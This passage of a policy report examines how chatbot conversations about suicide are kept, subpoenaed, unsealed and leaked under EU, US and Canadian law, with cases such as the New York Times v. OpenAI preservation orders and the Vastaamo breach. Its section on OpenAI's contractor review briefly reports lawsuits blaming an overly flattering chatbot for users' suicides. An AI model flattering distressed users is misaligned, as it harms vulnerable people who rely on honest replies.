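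Users in the EU can also ask to see and correct their data. OpenAI's account of safety summaries mentions no way for users to read or correct them, and this right partly makes up for that. But users won't think to ask for a summary unless they know one might exist.

The GDPR doesn't cover dead people's data, although member states may have their own rules. If a chatbot user died by suicide, the GDPR wouldn't give the parents a right to the transcript or require the company to erase it. HIPAA protects a patient's record for 50 years after death and lets the patient's legal representative request it. Bereaved parents would generally have a clearer way to obtain what their child told a hospital's chatbot in the United States than what the child told ChatGPT in Europe.

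In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind the companion app Replika, €5 million under the GDPR, partly because Luka had not identified a proper legal basis for using people's data.

### Logs under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires companies to keep some records, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system once it is in use.

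The system's provider, usually the company that developed it, must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, as activeMind.legal's *Article 19* sets out. An organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, has the same duty under the European Commission's *Article 26*. Data protection law can override both duties.

Article 12 doesn't require a chatbot's logs to include what the user typed. A hospital might comply by recording the time, the model version, the flag and what the system did next. Those records would keep the patient's words private, but an investigator couldn't tell from them whether the chatbot had replied badly.

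The six-month minimum would also be short for a family in the Raines' position. If it had applied to Adam's conversations, it would have protected only the logs from late February 2025 onwards when his parents sued in August. OpenAI could already have deleted the logs of any messages its systems flagged in December 2024.

The AI Act defines high-risk systems by their intended use. Annex III lists areas such as education, employment and policing, and Annex I covers AI in products that already have EU safety rules, including medical devices. A general chatbot isn't on either list, and neither is software that looks for despair or suicidal intent in typed messages. Annex III does include emotion recognition, but the act limits this to systems that use biometric data, such as a face or a voice. Software that infers despair from someone's tone in voice mode could therefore be high-risk.

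The hospital's chatbot could be high-risk if it counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment before sale, or if it helps decide which emergency patients staff should see first. A wellness app that makes no medical claims would probably fall into neither category.

Companies have more time to comply than the original law gave them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties because technical standards were late and compliance had proved more burdensome than expected:

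| High-risk system | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, such as emergency patient triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I, such as some medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A system already on the market by the relevant date must comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. The European Commission can reduce certain duties if a product's safety rules already provide equal protection.

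Articles 12, 19 and 26 therefore do not yet require companies to keep logs in any of the four settings. The amendments did not postpone companies' general duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI system. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that the act's transparency duties generally apply from 2 August 2026.

Another part of the AI Act, Article 55, already applies to the models behind general chatbots. Since August 2025, it has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents. These include cases where an AI system contributed, even indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary code of practice under which companies keep their documentation of such incidents for at least five years.

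A suicide could be a serious incident if a chatbot's harmful replies contributed to it. But the company first has to learn of the death and then assess the chatbot's part in it. If it has already deleted the conversation, it may have nothing to assess. Article 55's duty to document incidents doesn't require storing every transcript in case one occurs.

### Counting crisis referrals

California requires companion chatbot operators to report on safety without handing over any conversations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. An official analysis of the bill, the California Legislature's *SB 243*, contrasts companion apps such as Replika with general models such as ChatGPT. However, the statute defines companion chatbots by what they can do and exempts only narrow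 categories, such as bots used solely for customer service or productivity. Many people confide in ChatGPT, and it can remember earlier conversations, so OpenAI can't safely assume it is exempt.

An operator must have a protocol to prevent its chatbot from producing suicide and self-harm content. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the protocol must include a notification that refers them to a crisis service. From 1 July 2027, the operator must report three things each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention:

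1. How many crisis referral notifications it issued in the previous calendar year.
2. How it detects, removes and responds to users' expressions of suicidal thoughts.
3. How it prevents the chatbot from giving prohibited replies about suicide.

The report can't contain anything else, and the law specifically excludes identifiers and personal information about users. The office will publish data from the reports. The first reports are due in 2027, so they should cover referrals made in 2026.

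A company can produce this count without storing conversations. It could add one to a running total whenever the chatbot displayed a crisis notification, then delete the text. If the person in the example saw a notification after saying they wanted to die, California would learn that there had been one more referral, but nothing about the person.

But the referral count can't show how often the chatbot failed. For example, two companies could each have 1,000 users who express suicidal thoughts during a year. If one company refers 900 of them once, and the other refers 300 of them three times each and never refers the remaining 700, both would report 900 referrals. OpenAI's count of more than 100 referrals in the Raine case has the same weakness.

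An earlier version of the bill would also have required operators to report how often suicidal thoughts came up, whether the user raised them or the chatbot prompted them, according to a California Assembly analysis. Operators would have had to undergo regular outside audits and publish a summary of the findings. The state would then have had the number of suicidal conversations as well as the number of referrals, so it could at least have asked why one company referred far fewer people than another.

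The final law still requires operators to measure suicidal ideation with "evidence-based methods", but not to report the result. It gives no guidance on which methods are suitable, as Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots* points out. Companies that use different classifiers could therefore publish counts that aren't comparable.

SB 243 also gives companies a reason to keep more than a total. Someone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. If a user says the chatbot never offered a referral and the company says it did, each needs some record of the conversation as proof. A log entry with the account, the time and the notification would often be enough, but it would also mark the account holder as possibly suicidal, which the public report does not do.

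Other laws and proposals focus less on records. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services, but it does not require a yearly count. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026) describes a bill to strengthen SB 243's rules on sexual content for minors. The January 2026 version would have left the crisis reports unchanged. TechNet, a technology industry group, and its allies objected that legislators were expanding SB 243 before anyone could see how it worked. The objection has some merit for the reporting rules too, since no company has yet had to file a report.

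Canada's federal privacy law for businesses (PIPEDA) lets a company disclose personal information without consent to someone who needs it because of an emergency that threatens a person's life, health or security. The company must then notify the person whose information it disclosed in writing. The national alert threshold that David Eby proposed after the Tumbler Ridge shooting would make such disclosures mandatory in some cases. If the threshold covered suicidal users, it would carry the same risk of over-reporting as Gilman's duty to disclose.

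### Where the duties conflict

Most of these laws can operate together because they regulate different things. A company can give California a count of its referrals, delete a Washington resident's conversation on request and encrypt everything it still holds. In the United States, a separate statute, the Stored Communications Act, largely determines whether police or a court can obtain a conversation before the company deletes it. A legal hold can also suspend deletion.

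The EU's rules conflict in a circular way. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless data protection law provides otherwise, while the GDPR's right to erasure does not apply where another law requires the company to keep the data. If a patient asks a hospital to erase a high-risk chatbot's log after two months, each law defers to the other. The hospital would probably be safest deleting the patient's words and keeping a minimal log under a code instead of a name. Doing so would satisfy more of both laws than keeping or deleting everything, but it would remove the evidence needed to judge the chatbot's reply.

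| Law | What companies must keep | What they must protect | What they must delete | Conflict that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | No set period for medical records, but state laws often require years | Identifiable health information, with stricter rules for psychotherapy notes | Nothing at the patient's request | A patient can't erase a disclosure from the record |
| FTC Act and breach rule | No conversations or safety logs | Health data against deceptive use, with notice of breaches | Only what a promise or an FTC order requires | A company can comply while keeping conversations indefinitely |
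| Washington's My Health My Data Act | No conversations or safety logs | Health data, including an algorithm's inferences | Health data on request | There is no clear exception for self-harm logs |
| Utah's mental-health chatbot law | No conversations or safety logs | Health information and user input against sale and most sharing | Nothing | The sharing ban may block emergency alerts |
| GDPR | No general minimum | Health data, probably including mistaken flags | Data the company no longer needs, and data on request unless an exception applies | Erasure can remove evidence of a harmful reply |
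| AI Act | High-risk systems' logs for at least six months, from December 2027 or August 2028; documentation of serious incidents for the most capable models | Personal data in logs, as the GDPR requires | Nothing under the logging rules | The logging duty and the right to erasure defer to each other |
| California's SB 243 | A yearly count of crisis referrals, for reports from July 2027 | Users' identities, by leaving them out of reports | Nothing | The count misses failures, while the right to sue encourages companies to keep more |

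## Whether stored conversations can be kept from courts and police

If a company still holds a conversation, a court can usually order the company to hand it over. In the United States, how easily someone can get a conversation depends more on who they are, and whether they go to the company or the user, than on how sensitive it is.

### The routes to a transcript

Suppose the adult who told ChatGPT about wanting to die later ends up in a custody dispute, or comes to the attention of the police. Lawyers and investigators have several ways to get the conversation:

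| Route | What the person asking must show | Whether the user finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery, the exchange of evidence between the two sides of a lawsuit | That the material is relevant, proportionate to the case and not privileged | Yes if the user is a party, but not necessarily if only the company is |
| Civil subpoena to the company | Relevance to a lawsuit | OpenAI gives notice first "where legally possible and appropriate" |
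| Government subpoena or court order for account details | Relevance to an investigation, with specific facts for some court orders | Before disclosure, unless the law forbids it or OpenAI sees exceptional circumstances |
| Search warrant for the conversation itself | Probable cause, which a judge must accept | The same as for a government subpoena |
| Emergency request from the police | A danger of death or serious injury that the data would help to prevent | Perhaps only afterwards |
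| Search of the user's phone or computer | Usually a warrant or the owner's consent | Usually, because the police take the device |

The rows on government requests to the company are based on OpenAI's policy (2026), which took effect on 1 January. The row on civil subpoenas is based on its April instructions for lawyers (OpenAI, 2026). Users in the European Economic Area (EEA) and Switzerland deal with OpenAI's Irish company, and Irish police need a judge-authorised order. Police elsewhere usually have to go through diplomatic channels.

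Probable cause means good reason, backed by sworn facts, to believe that a search will turn up evidence of a crime. Having suicidal thoughts is not a crime, so police would struggle to get a warrant for the chats of someone who had not threatened anyone. The emergency route does not require evidence of a crime, and the person in danger can be the user. An officer searching for a missing man who had said goodbye to his family could ask OpenAI for the man's recent chats without going to a judge. The officer would have to explain why there was no time to get a warrant, and OpenAI could still refuse.

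OpenAI tells police that it will release conversations only in response to a warrant or its equivalent. On its page for civil lawyers, it says only that it will produce what the law permits. OpenAI may object if a lawyer requests an opponent's chats without first trying to get them from the opponent. Such an objection does little for the user's privacy, since a parent in a custody case, for example, generally has to hand over relevant chats anyway.

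It is also unclear which rule covers a self-harm flag. Anthropic's report on government requests gives prompts and replies as examples of content, and names and email addresses as examples of non-content data, but a classifier's score fits neither set of examples. OpenAI's policy does not define the two terms. If a score counts as non-content data, the police could learn, without showing a judge probable cause, that software had marked someone as suicidal.

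Police can also ask OpenAI to preserve an account's data for 90 days, and then for another 90, while they seek a warrant or other legal order. They don't need a judge's approval for this, and OpenAI says only that it may tell the user.

### Disclosures that helped the other side

For people in distress who have committed no crime, civil lawsuits are probably the bigger risk. When Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, for example, the company's defence relied on what Adam had told ChatGPT about his earlier suicidal thoughts. OpenAI needed no subpoena or warrant because it already held the record. Rules about what a company may give to outsiders don't stop it from using a conversation in its own defence.

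This use of the transcript may have been fair, because a court deciding what caused a death needs to know about earlier symptoms. But people who tell a chatbot about an old illness probably don't foresee that the company may later cite it to defend itself.

### How often governments ask

OpenAI's counts for late 2024, late 2025 and early 2026 show a steep rise in requests for data. The numbers in brackets are requests that led the company to disclose data. The early 2026 row, from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, shows requests only.

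| Company and period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 (43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 (7) | 2 (2) | 0 |

Requests to OpenAI for the content of conversations rose elevenfold in 18 months but remain rare for a service with more than 900 million weekly users. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed content from 84 accounts.

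OpenAI complied with 83% of content requests in that half-year but with only one of ten emergency requests. The low emergency rate suggests the company does not simply accept an officer's word that a life is at stake, although ten cases are too few to conclude much.

The table also excludes civil subpoenas, searches of people's own devices and cases that a company reports to the police on its own initiative. OpenAI made more than 200 such referrals from July to September 2026, whereas it received 28 emergency requests in the previous half-year. A conversation about violence may therefore be more likely to reach the police through a referral from OpenAI than through an emergency request from an officer. None of the counts separates people who were suicidal from suspects in ordinary crimes.

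### *United States v. Heppner*

When the police search a suspect's computer, the chatbot company's policies on warrants and notice do not apply. The suspect can still argue that a conversation is privileged. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive charged with fraud, made this argument in *United States v. Heppner* (2026).

Heppner had used Claude to work through his defence after he learned he was under investigation. His lawyers had not told him to, though he later gave them the results. FBI agents found records of the exchanges on devices they seized from his home, and prosecutors wanted to read them.

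In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect Heppner's conversations with Claude. He reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that Heppner could not reasonably expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to collect what users typed, train on it and disclose it to others, including the government. Sending the material to his lawyers afterwards did not make it privileged. Rakoff also refused to treat it as a lawyer's preparation for trial, since Heppner had written it on his own initiative. He left open whether the answer would differ if a lawyer had directed a client to use the chatbot.

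The case was about legal advice, so it does not decide whether a conversation about suicide could be privileged. But its reasoning applies easily to the therapy privilege from *Jaffee v. Redmond*, since a chatbot is neither a lawyer nor a licensed therapist. Rakoff's point about confidentiality is a bigger problem for safety policy, because a company that tells users its staff may read flagged messages and contact the police gives prosecutors a better argument that the conversation was never confidential.

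### The order that stopped deletion

Deleting a conversation can fail to keep it out of court, as the lawsuit that *The New York Times* and other newspapers brought against OpenAI shows. The newspapers accuse OpenAI of copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's output logs as evidence that it reproduces their articles.

Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling evidence disputes in the case, at first refused to make OpenAI preserve everything. In January 2025 she asked whether the company could set aside the chats that users had asked it to delete, or anonymise them. OpenAI objected to a broad order, citing users' wishes and privacy laws. By May it had not said whether it would set the deleted chats aside voluntarily. The newspapers argued that it was deleting a significant number of chats.

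On 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs "that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI's reluctance to offer a narrower solution had made a broad order more likely.

According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and developers who used OpenAI's models through its API, the interface for outside software. It exempted ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, the versions for large organisations and universities. It also did not affect business customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI never stored their prompts or replies. Someone who confided in the free version at home therefore lost the normal deletion rules that still applied to an employee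 using a company's Enterprise account.

OpenAI's duty to keep preserving newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that the parties filed in October. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required the company to store the data it had already set aside, except for data from requests made in the EEA, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. OpenAI also had to keep preserving chats from accounts linked to websites that the newspapers had listed, wherever the users were.

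Suppose an American told ChatGPT on 1 May 2025 that they wanted to die, and deleted the chat the next day. OpenAI would normally have erased it by 1 June, but the order arrived on 13 May, so the company kept the chat. The September agreement did not restart the deletion or set a date for erasing the saved data. If the same person had written from France, the agreement would have released OpenAI from keeping the chat.

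OpenAI's policy says that the company will erase a deleted chat within 30 days unless it has to keep the chat "for legal or security reasons", so OpenAI did not break its promise to delete. But a user who deletes a chat cannot know whether that exception applies, and a judge can trigger it in a lawsuit that has nothing to do with the user.

OpenAI said in October 2025 that only a small, audited legal and security team could open the preserved chats, and that it would not give them to the newspapers "at this time". The order therefore mainly created a risk that these users' chats would be disclosed. The chats that OpenAI did have to hand over came from its ordinary storage.

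### Twenty million conversations

The newspapers first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, then asked the court for 120 million and finally agreed to 20 million. They expected to analyse the whole sample, but OpenAI wanted to search it and hand over only the conversations related to the newspapers' articles.

On 7 November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations after removing identifying details, and on 3 December she declined to reconsider. She reasoned that conversations that copied an article would support the newspapers' claims, while the rest could support OpenAI's fair use defence, which depends partly on how people normally use ChatGPT. OpenAI had therefore helped to make unrelated conversations relevant by raising that defence.

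In a formal objection filed on 10 December, OpenAI (2025) argued that Wang had given too little weight to people who had no part in the case and no chance to object. It made several points:

- Removing names does not remove medical details, finances or other facts that are private without identifying anyone.
- Wang had let the *Times* withhold its own staff's chat logs, which contained similar private information.
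- A protective order, which restricts who may see evidence and what they may do with it, cannot undo the first disclosure to the other side.
- The parties could find copied articles with search terms and n-gram matching, which looks for identical runs of words. They could study everything else through classifiers, without reading it.

The last point is OpenAI's strongest. The newspapers' expert had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations were relevant to their works, which is 200 to 1,200 conversations in a sample of 20 million. OpenAI has estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking. If the same share applied to conversations, about 10,000 in the sample would contain such signs. This is a rough guess, because the two shares may differ, but the sample probably held many more disclosures of distress than conversations relevant to the newspapers' works.

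Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026, finding them "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. Because the test is whether the magistrate judge made a clear mistake, Stein could have preferred a different solution and still upheld hers.

National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the safeguards that both judges found sufficient. OpenAI had to produce 20 million conversations instead of tens of billions, it would de-identify them, and a protective order already covered evidence in the case. Stein added that no legal authority required Wang to choose the least burdensome method or explain why she had rejected OpenAI's alternative.

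OpenAI had relied on *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, a 2010 appeals court decision that blocked the wholesale disclosure of wiretapped phone calls. Stein thought the privacy interests in that case were much stronger, because investigators had recorded people secretly and perhaps illegally. National Law Review quotes Stein as saying that ChatGPT users had "voluntarily submitted their communications".

Stein's distinction makes sense as a comparison with wiretapping, but it is weak evidence of what users expected. People also choose to speak to a therapist, and no one takes that as agreement to let strangers' lawyers read the notes.

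The safeguards offer some protection, but how much varies from person to person. If OpenAI held 20 billion conversations and chose the sample at random, each conversation had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being included. Someone with one conversation could reasonably ignore that risk, but someone with 1,000 had about a 63% chance of having at least one in the sample.

OpenAI has also described the second safeguard in different ways. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI tells the public that its process aims to remove or mask identifying details "and other private information". In court, it relied on sworn statements that the process is not designed to remove medical details and similar facts. It is safer for people who disclosed an illness to assume that the sworn description is correct.

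An argument for letting the newspapers see the whole sample is that, if OpenAI ran every search itself, they would have to trust the company they were suing to find the evidence against it. A neutral expert could have run the searches instead, which would have addressed that concern without giving either side's lawyers the unrelated conversations.

OpenAI says it complied with the ruling, using access controls designed to stop the *Times* from copying or printing irrelevant chats. On 9 March 2026, Wang ordered the company to produce 88 million more logs, from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected works, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Her order called for a suitable protocol to de-identify these logs too, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery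 disputes* (2026) reports. The first sample had been found acceptable partly because it was small, and the second was more than four times as large.

The dispute over evidence continued in July, when the newspapers asked a judge to sanction OpenAI, alleging that it was hiding important evidence, according to AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026).

### Unsealing the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats

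The newspapers' lawyers must keep the 20 million conversations confidential. A conversation loses much of that protection when a party files it with the court, because the public has a general right to see court records. On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley applied this principle to Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT logs in the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

OpenAI and Sam Altman wanted the logs kept under seal. Corley ruled that they had not shown specific, compelling reasons that outweighed the case for public access, as CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports. She rejected their arguments in turn:

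| Reason for sealing | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| The logs as a whole should stay secret | News coverage had already revealed many of the conversations, which made a blanket request "particularly inappropriate" |
| The Canadian police were still investigating | The police had not asked for sealing |
| British Columbia's privacy law protected the material | OpenAI referred to the law only vaguely, no one there had claimed a privacy interest in more than a month, and the province opposed sealing |
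| The Stored Communications Act barred disclosure | OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT |

The plaintiffs had asked for narrower redactions. Corley allowed them for passages such as tactical advice on making explosives or other weapons, and gave the parties 14 days to meet about a precise proposal. She refused to redact possible sexual content involving a minor, because the cases depend on how ChatGPT responded to someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues". She set the release of everything else for 8 December.

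That refusal is the part of the ruling most relevant to people in distress. Mental illness is normally a reason to keep a record private, but here it made the record more important to the public because the lawsuits concern how a chatbot answered a troubled user. The same would be true in most cases about a chatbot's replies to a suicidal person.

Corley also treated the lack of objections as a sign that no one's privacy was at stake. But Van Rootselaar was dead and so could not object, and neither could her mother and brother, who had also died and were perhaps the relatives she was most likely to have written about. In such cases, a judge could appoint a lawyer to speak for the user and for other people named in a transcript. Here, the public interest in how ChatGPT had answered her would probably still have prevailed.

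### What the Stored Communications Act does

The Stored Communications Act, a federal law from 1986, restricts when companies that carry or store people's electronic communications may disclose them. A covered company may not voluntarily reveal the contents of a customer's messages, with a few exceptions such as the user's consent or an emergency. The Act also sets out what the government must produce to compel disclosure, from a subpoena for basic account details to a warrant for contents.

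The Act has no exception for civil subpoenas. Courts have therefore generally held that a litigant can't force an email provider to hand over the contents of someone's messages and must ask the account holder instead. If ChatGPT had the same protection, a lawyer in a custody case could not get a parent's conversations from OpenAI without the parent's consent.

The Act covers two kinds of service, and a chatbot does not fit neatly into either. An "electronic communication service" lets people send and receive messages, as email does. But ChatGPT users write to software that OpenAI runs, so OpenAI seems more like the recipient of their messages than the carrier, and recipients may generally disclose what people send them. A "remote computing service" stores or processes data for customers, which seems closer to what OpenAI does. But the Act protects the contents only if the company has no authority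 to use them for other purposes. OpenAI trains models on many users' chats unless they opt out, and it scans conversations for danger, so it might not meet that condition.

Safety monitoring conflicts with legal protection because the more a company uses conversations for its own purposes, the weaker its claim that it merely stores them for someone else. A court might regard scanning for suicidal intent as part of the service, but training the next model is harder to describe that way.

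The definition of "contents" could also settle whether police may get a self-harm score with a subpoena. It covers any information about a message's "substance, purport, or meaning", which seems to include such a score. Without the Act, the answer would depend largely on company policy and the Constitution.

Corley's ruling is narrow. She found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applies, but left open whether it does, so OpenAI could make a fuller argument next time. She was deciding whether the public could see documents already before the court, not whether police could demand conversations without a warrant. A trial judge's ruling also does not bind other judges, even in the same courthouse. A decision by the federal appeals court above her would bind trial courts across much of the western United States.

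Lawyers will cite the ruling anyway, because there is little else on the question. OpenAI has not always relied on the Act. In its December 2025 objection in the newspapers' case, it argued proportionality instead, although a law against disclosing users' messages would have been a much stronger defence.

If the Act does not cover chatbots, police may still need a warrant under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. The U.S. Supreme Court long held that people lose this protection for information they voluntarily give to a company, but in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) it refused to apply that rule to phone location records. Courts could treat chatbot conversations the same way, since a detailed account of someone's suicidal thoughts is at least as revealing as a map of their movements. The policies of OpenAI and Anthropic already describe warrants as the normal way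 to get the content of conversations, but the companies can change those policies at any time.

### What protects a conversation in practice

If a company deletes chats before anyone requests them, it has nothing to hand over. But a legal hold can arrive during a 30-day retention period, and Wang's order covered chats that were already due to be deleted. Zero data retention avoids this problem, and in 2025 it was the only arrangement that left OpenAI with nothing to preserve. OpenAI offers it to business customers, so a person using ordinary ChatGPT can't choose it. A wellness app built on OpenAI's models could, but the app's owner might keep its own copy. The Raines' case shows the drawback of keeping no record, which is that no one can later find out from the company what the chatbot said.

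Encryption can protect a stored conversation if only the user holds the key. OpenAI could then obey a warrant or a legal hold and hand over text that only the user could read. But the chatbot has to process readable text to answer, and the exception OpenAI has in mind for critical risks would probably affect people in crisis more than most. The key would also be on the user's phone, so encryption would not have helped Heppner once the FBI had unlocked his devices.

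Protective orders give people less privacy than companies and courts sometimes imply. They can usefully stop the newspapers from publishing a stranger's confession or using it for another purpose. But they take effect only when the other side is about to see the material, and the Tumbler Ridge ruling shows that secrecy may end when a conversation becomes evidence in the public file.

Congress could do more than any of these measures by stating that the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots. That would put the warrant requirement into law and make civil litigants seek conversations from the user instead of the company. To help people in distress, the amendment would also have to let companies scan for danger without losing the Act's protection, and define flags and safety summaries as contents of communications.

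Even if the Act were amended, users would still have to produce their own chats when they are parties to a lawsuit. Only a privilege like the one Altman has proposed would let them refuse.

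## How sensitive conversations leak, and whether removing names protects people

When a conversation leaks, no one gets a chance to object first, as someone usually does with a court order, and the person who wrote it may never find out. Hackers have stolen records of people in distress, companies have left databases open, sharing features have made private chats public, and contractors have read them for work. Removing names is the usual safeguard, but the details people give about their lives can still identify them.

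### The theft of Vastaamo's therapy records

The best-documented theft of records of sensitive conversations was from Vastaamo, a private company that ran psychotherapy centres across Finland. In 2018, before ChatGPT existed, a hacker copied its patient database, which held the names, national identity numbers and therapy notes of about 33,000 people.

In autumn 2020 an extortionist demanded 40 bitcoin, then worth about €450,000, from the company. He began posting patients' records on the dark web in batches, then emailed patients and asked for €200 in bitcoin, or €500 if they were slow to pay. He also uploaded the whole database at one point, apparently by mistake, which allowed other people to copy it.

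In April 2024 a Finnish district court sentenced Aleksanteri Kivimäki to six years and three months in prison for the hack and blackmail. It convicted him of more than 20,000 counts of attempted aggravated extortion and 20 of aggravated extortion. He denied the crimes and appealed. Vastaamo had gone bankrupt in 2021, the year Finland's data protection authority fined it €608,000 for poor security and for failing to report the breach. The authority found that the company must have known about the breach by March 2019, about 19 months before patients did.

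The notes were therapists' summaries, not transcripts, but a few sentences next to a name were enough for extortion. Few patients seem to have paid, but the low chance of payment did not protect the others from threats, because emailing 20,000 people costs almost nothing. A thief who took chatbot transcripts today could also use a language model to find the most damaging ones.

Chatbot companies often know less about who their users are than Vastaamo did, since an account may need only an email address. But many addresses contain a real name. When hackers broke into the companion site Muah.ai in 2024, they took 1.9 million email addresses along with users' prompts.

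### Open databases and shared links

Data can leak without a break-in if a company leaves its storage open. In January 2025 the cloud security company Wiz found a database at the Chinese chatbot company DeepSeek that anyone could read without a password. The news site Cybernews found a similar lapse at Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, two companion apps from one developer. The apps' leaked data had no names or email addresses, but it included IP addresses and device identifiers, which can help trace a user.

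The largest case involved Chat & Ask AI, an app that passes users' messages to models from OpenAI and other companies. An independent researcher found that a misconfigured database gave him access to users' messages, including requests for a painless way to die and for help writing a suicide note. OpenAI's security could not have protected these people, because the app kept its own copy of their messages.

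Conversations can also be exposed when users share them. ChatGPT used to show people who shared a chat a box they could tick to make it "discoverable". The label said that the chat could then appear in web searches, but *ChatGPT leaks*, a post on a privacy blog, points out that some people may not have understood what that meant. Someone sending a painful conversation to one friend could easily have ticked the box without meaning to publish it.

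Google indexed these chats, and a researcher collected them. The collection ranged from confidential contracts to conversations in which people tried to understand their relationships, according to 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google*. OpenAI did not dispute the figure of nearly 100,000. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, told 404 Media that the feature had been a "short-lived experiment" requiring users to opt in, and that the company had removed it. Removing the feature could not delete the researcher's copy. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable* describes another set of shared chats on the Internet Archive, a library of saved web pages. Forbes found that search engines had also indexed shared conversations with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI.

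| Incident | Amount exposed | Who found it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek database, January 2025 | More than 1 million log entries, some containing chats | Wiz |
| Shared ChatGPT chats on Google, 2025 | Nearly 100,000 conversations | A researcher who stayed anonymous |
| Shared chats on the Internet Archive, 2025 | More than 130,000 conversations | A researcher |
| Shared Grok chats in search engines, 2025 | More than 370,000 conversations | Forbes |
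| Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, 2025 | More than 43 million messages | Cybernews |
| Chat & Ask AI, January 2026 | About 300 million messages from more than 25 million users | An independent researcher |

A single conversation can contain dozens of messages, so the rows are not directly comparable. Some shared chats may also appear in more than one collection. The table doesn't show how many people read the material, and someone else could have copied the databases before researchers reported them.

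Software faults can expose chats even when nobody has attacked, shared or misconfigured anything. In March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after a bug showed the titles of some users' chats to strangers, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT user finds other people's private conversations and passwords in his history*. ChatGPT bases its titles on what people write, so even a title could reveal that someone had asked about suicide. *Oddest ChatGPT leaks yet* describes a later case in which an analyst named Packer alleged that a faulty prompt box had passed users' prompts to Google.

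### Contractors who read ChatGPT conversations

Some exposure is company policy. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported on 14 September that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and criticise the replies. The contractors check whether ChatGPT answered the question, and mark it down for flattery or pretending to be human. This work could make ChatGPT safer for people in distress, since several lawsuits blame an overly flattering model for users' suicides.

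The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information before they read the conversations. But it acknowledged to Cox that sensitive details can get through. Constantin (2026) explains in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that contractors can also see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt. The summary sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for before and where they may live, so a contractor might learn more about someone from it than from the conversation.

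Project Lily is separate from the teams that look for threats of harm or self-harm, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026). A contractor could therefore read a despairing message that no classifier had flagged. If signs of suicidal thinking are as common in conversations as OpenAI estimates they are in messages, a random sample of one million conversations would include about 500 with such signs, unless OpenAI filtered them out.

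Later in September, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI. They allege that the company misled them about their privacy, because "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. No court has ruled on these allegations. The number is at least plausible, since 300 contractors each reading 100 conversations a day would get through a million in about seven weeks.

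OpenAI's response to the reporting suggests it might defend itself by pointing to what it discloses to users. The company did not answer when Cox asked where it told users that people may read their chats, but it pointed to a help page after he published. Its policy also says that authorised staff and service providers may access users' content to improve its models, and users can opt out of this use. In a different privacy suit, over queries that OpenAI allegedly passed to Meta and Google, the company argued in August that the user had consented to its terms and privacy policy (MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) quotes the filing). That argument may succeed in court, but accepting the terms is weak evidence of what users understood. A person who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably don't imagine a contractor analysing their chats.

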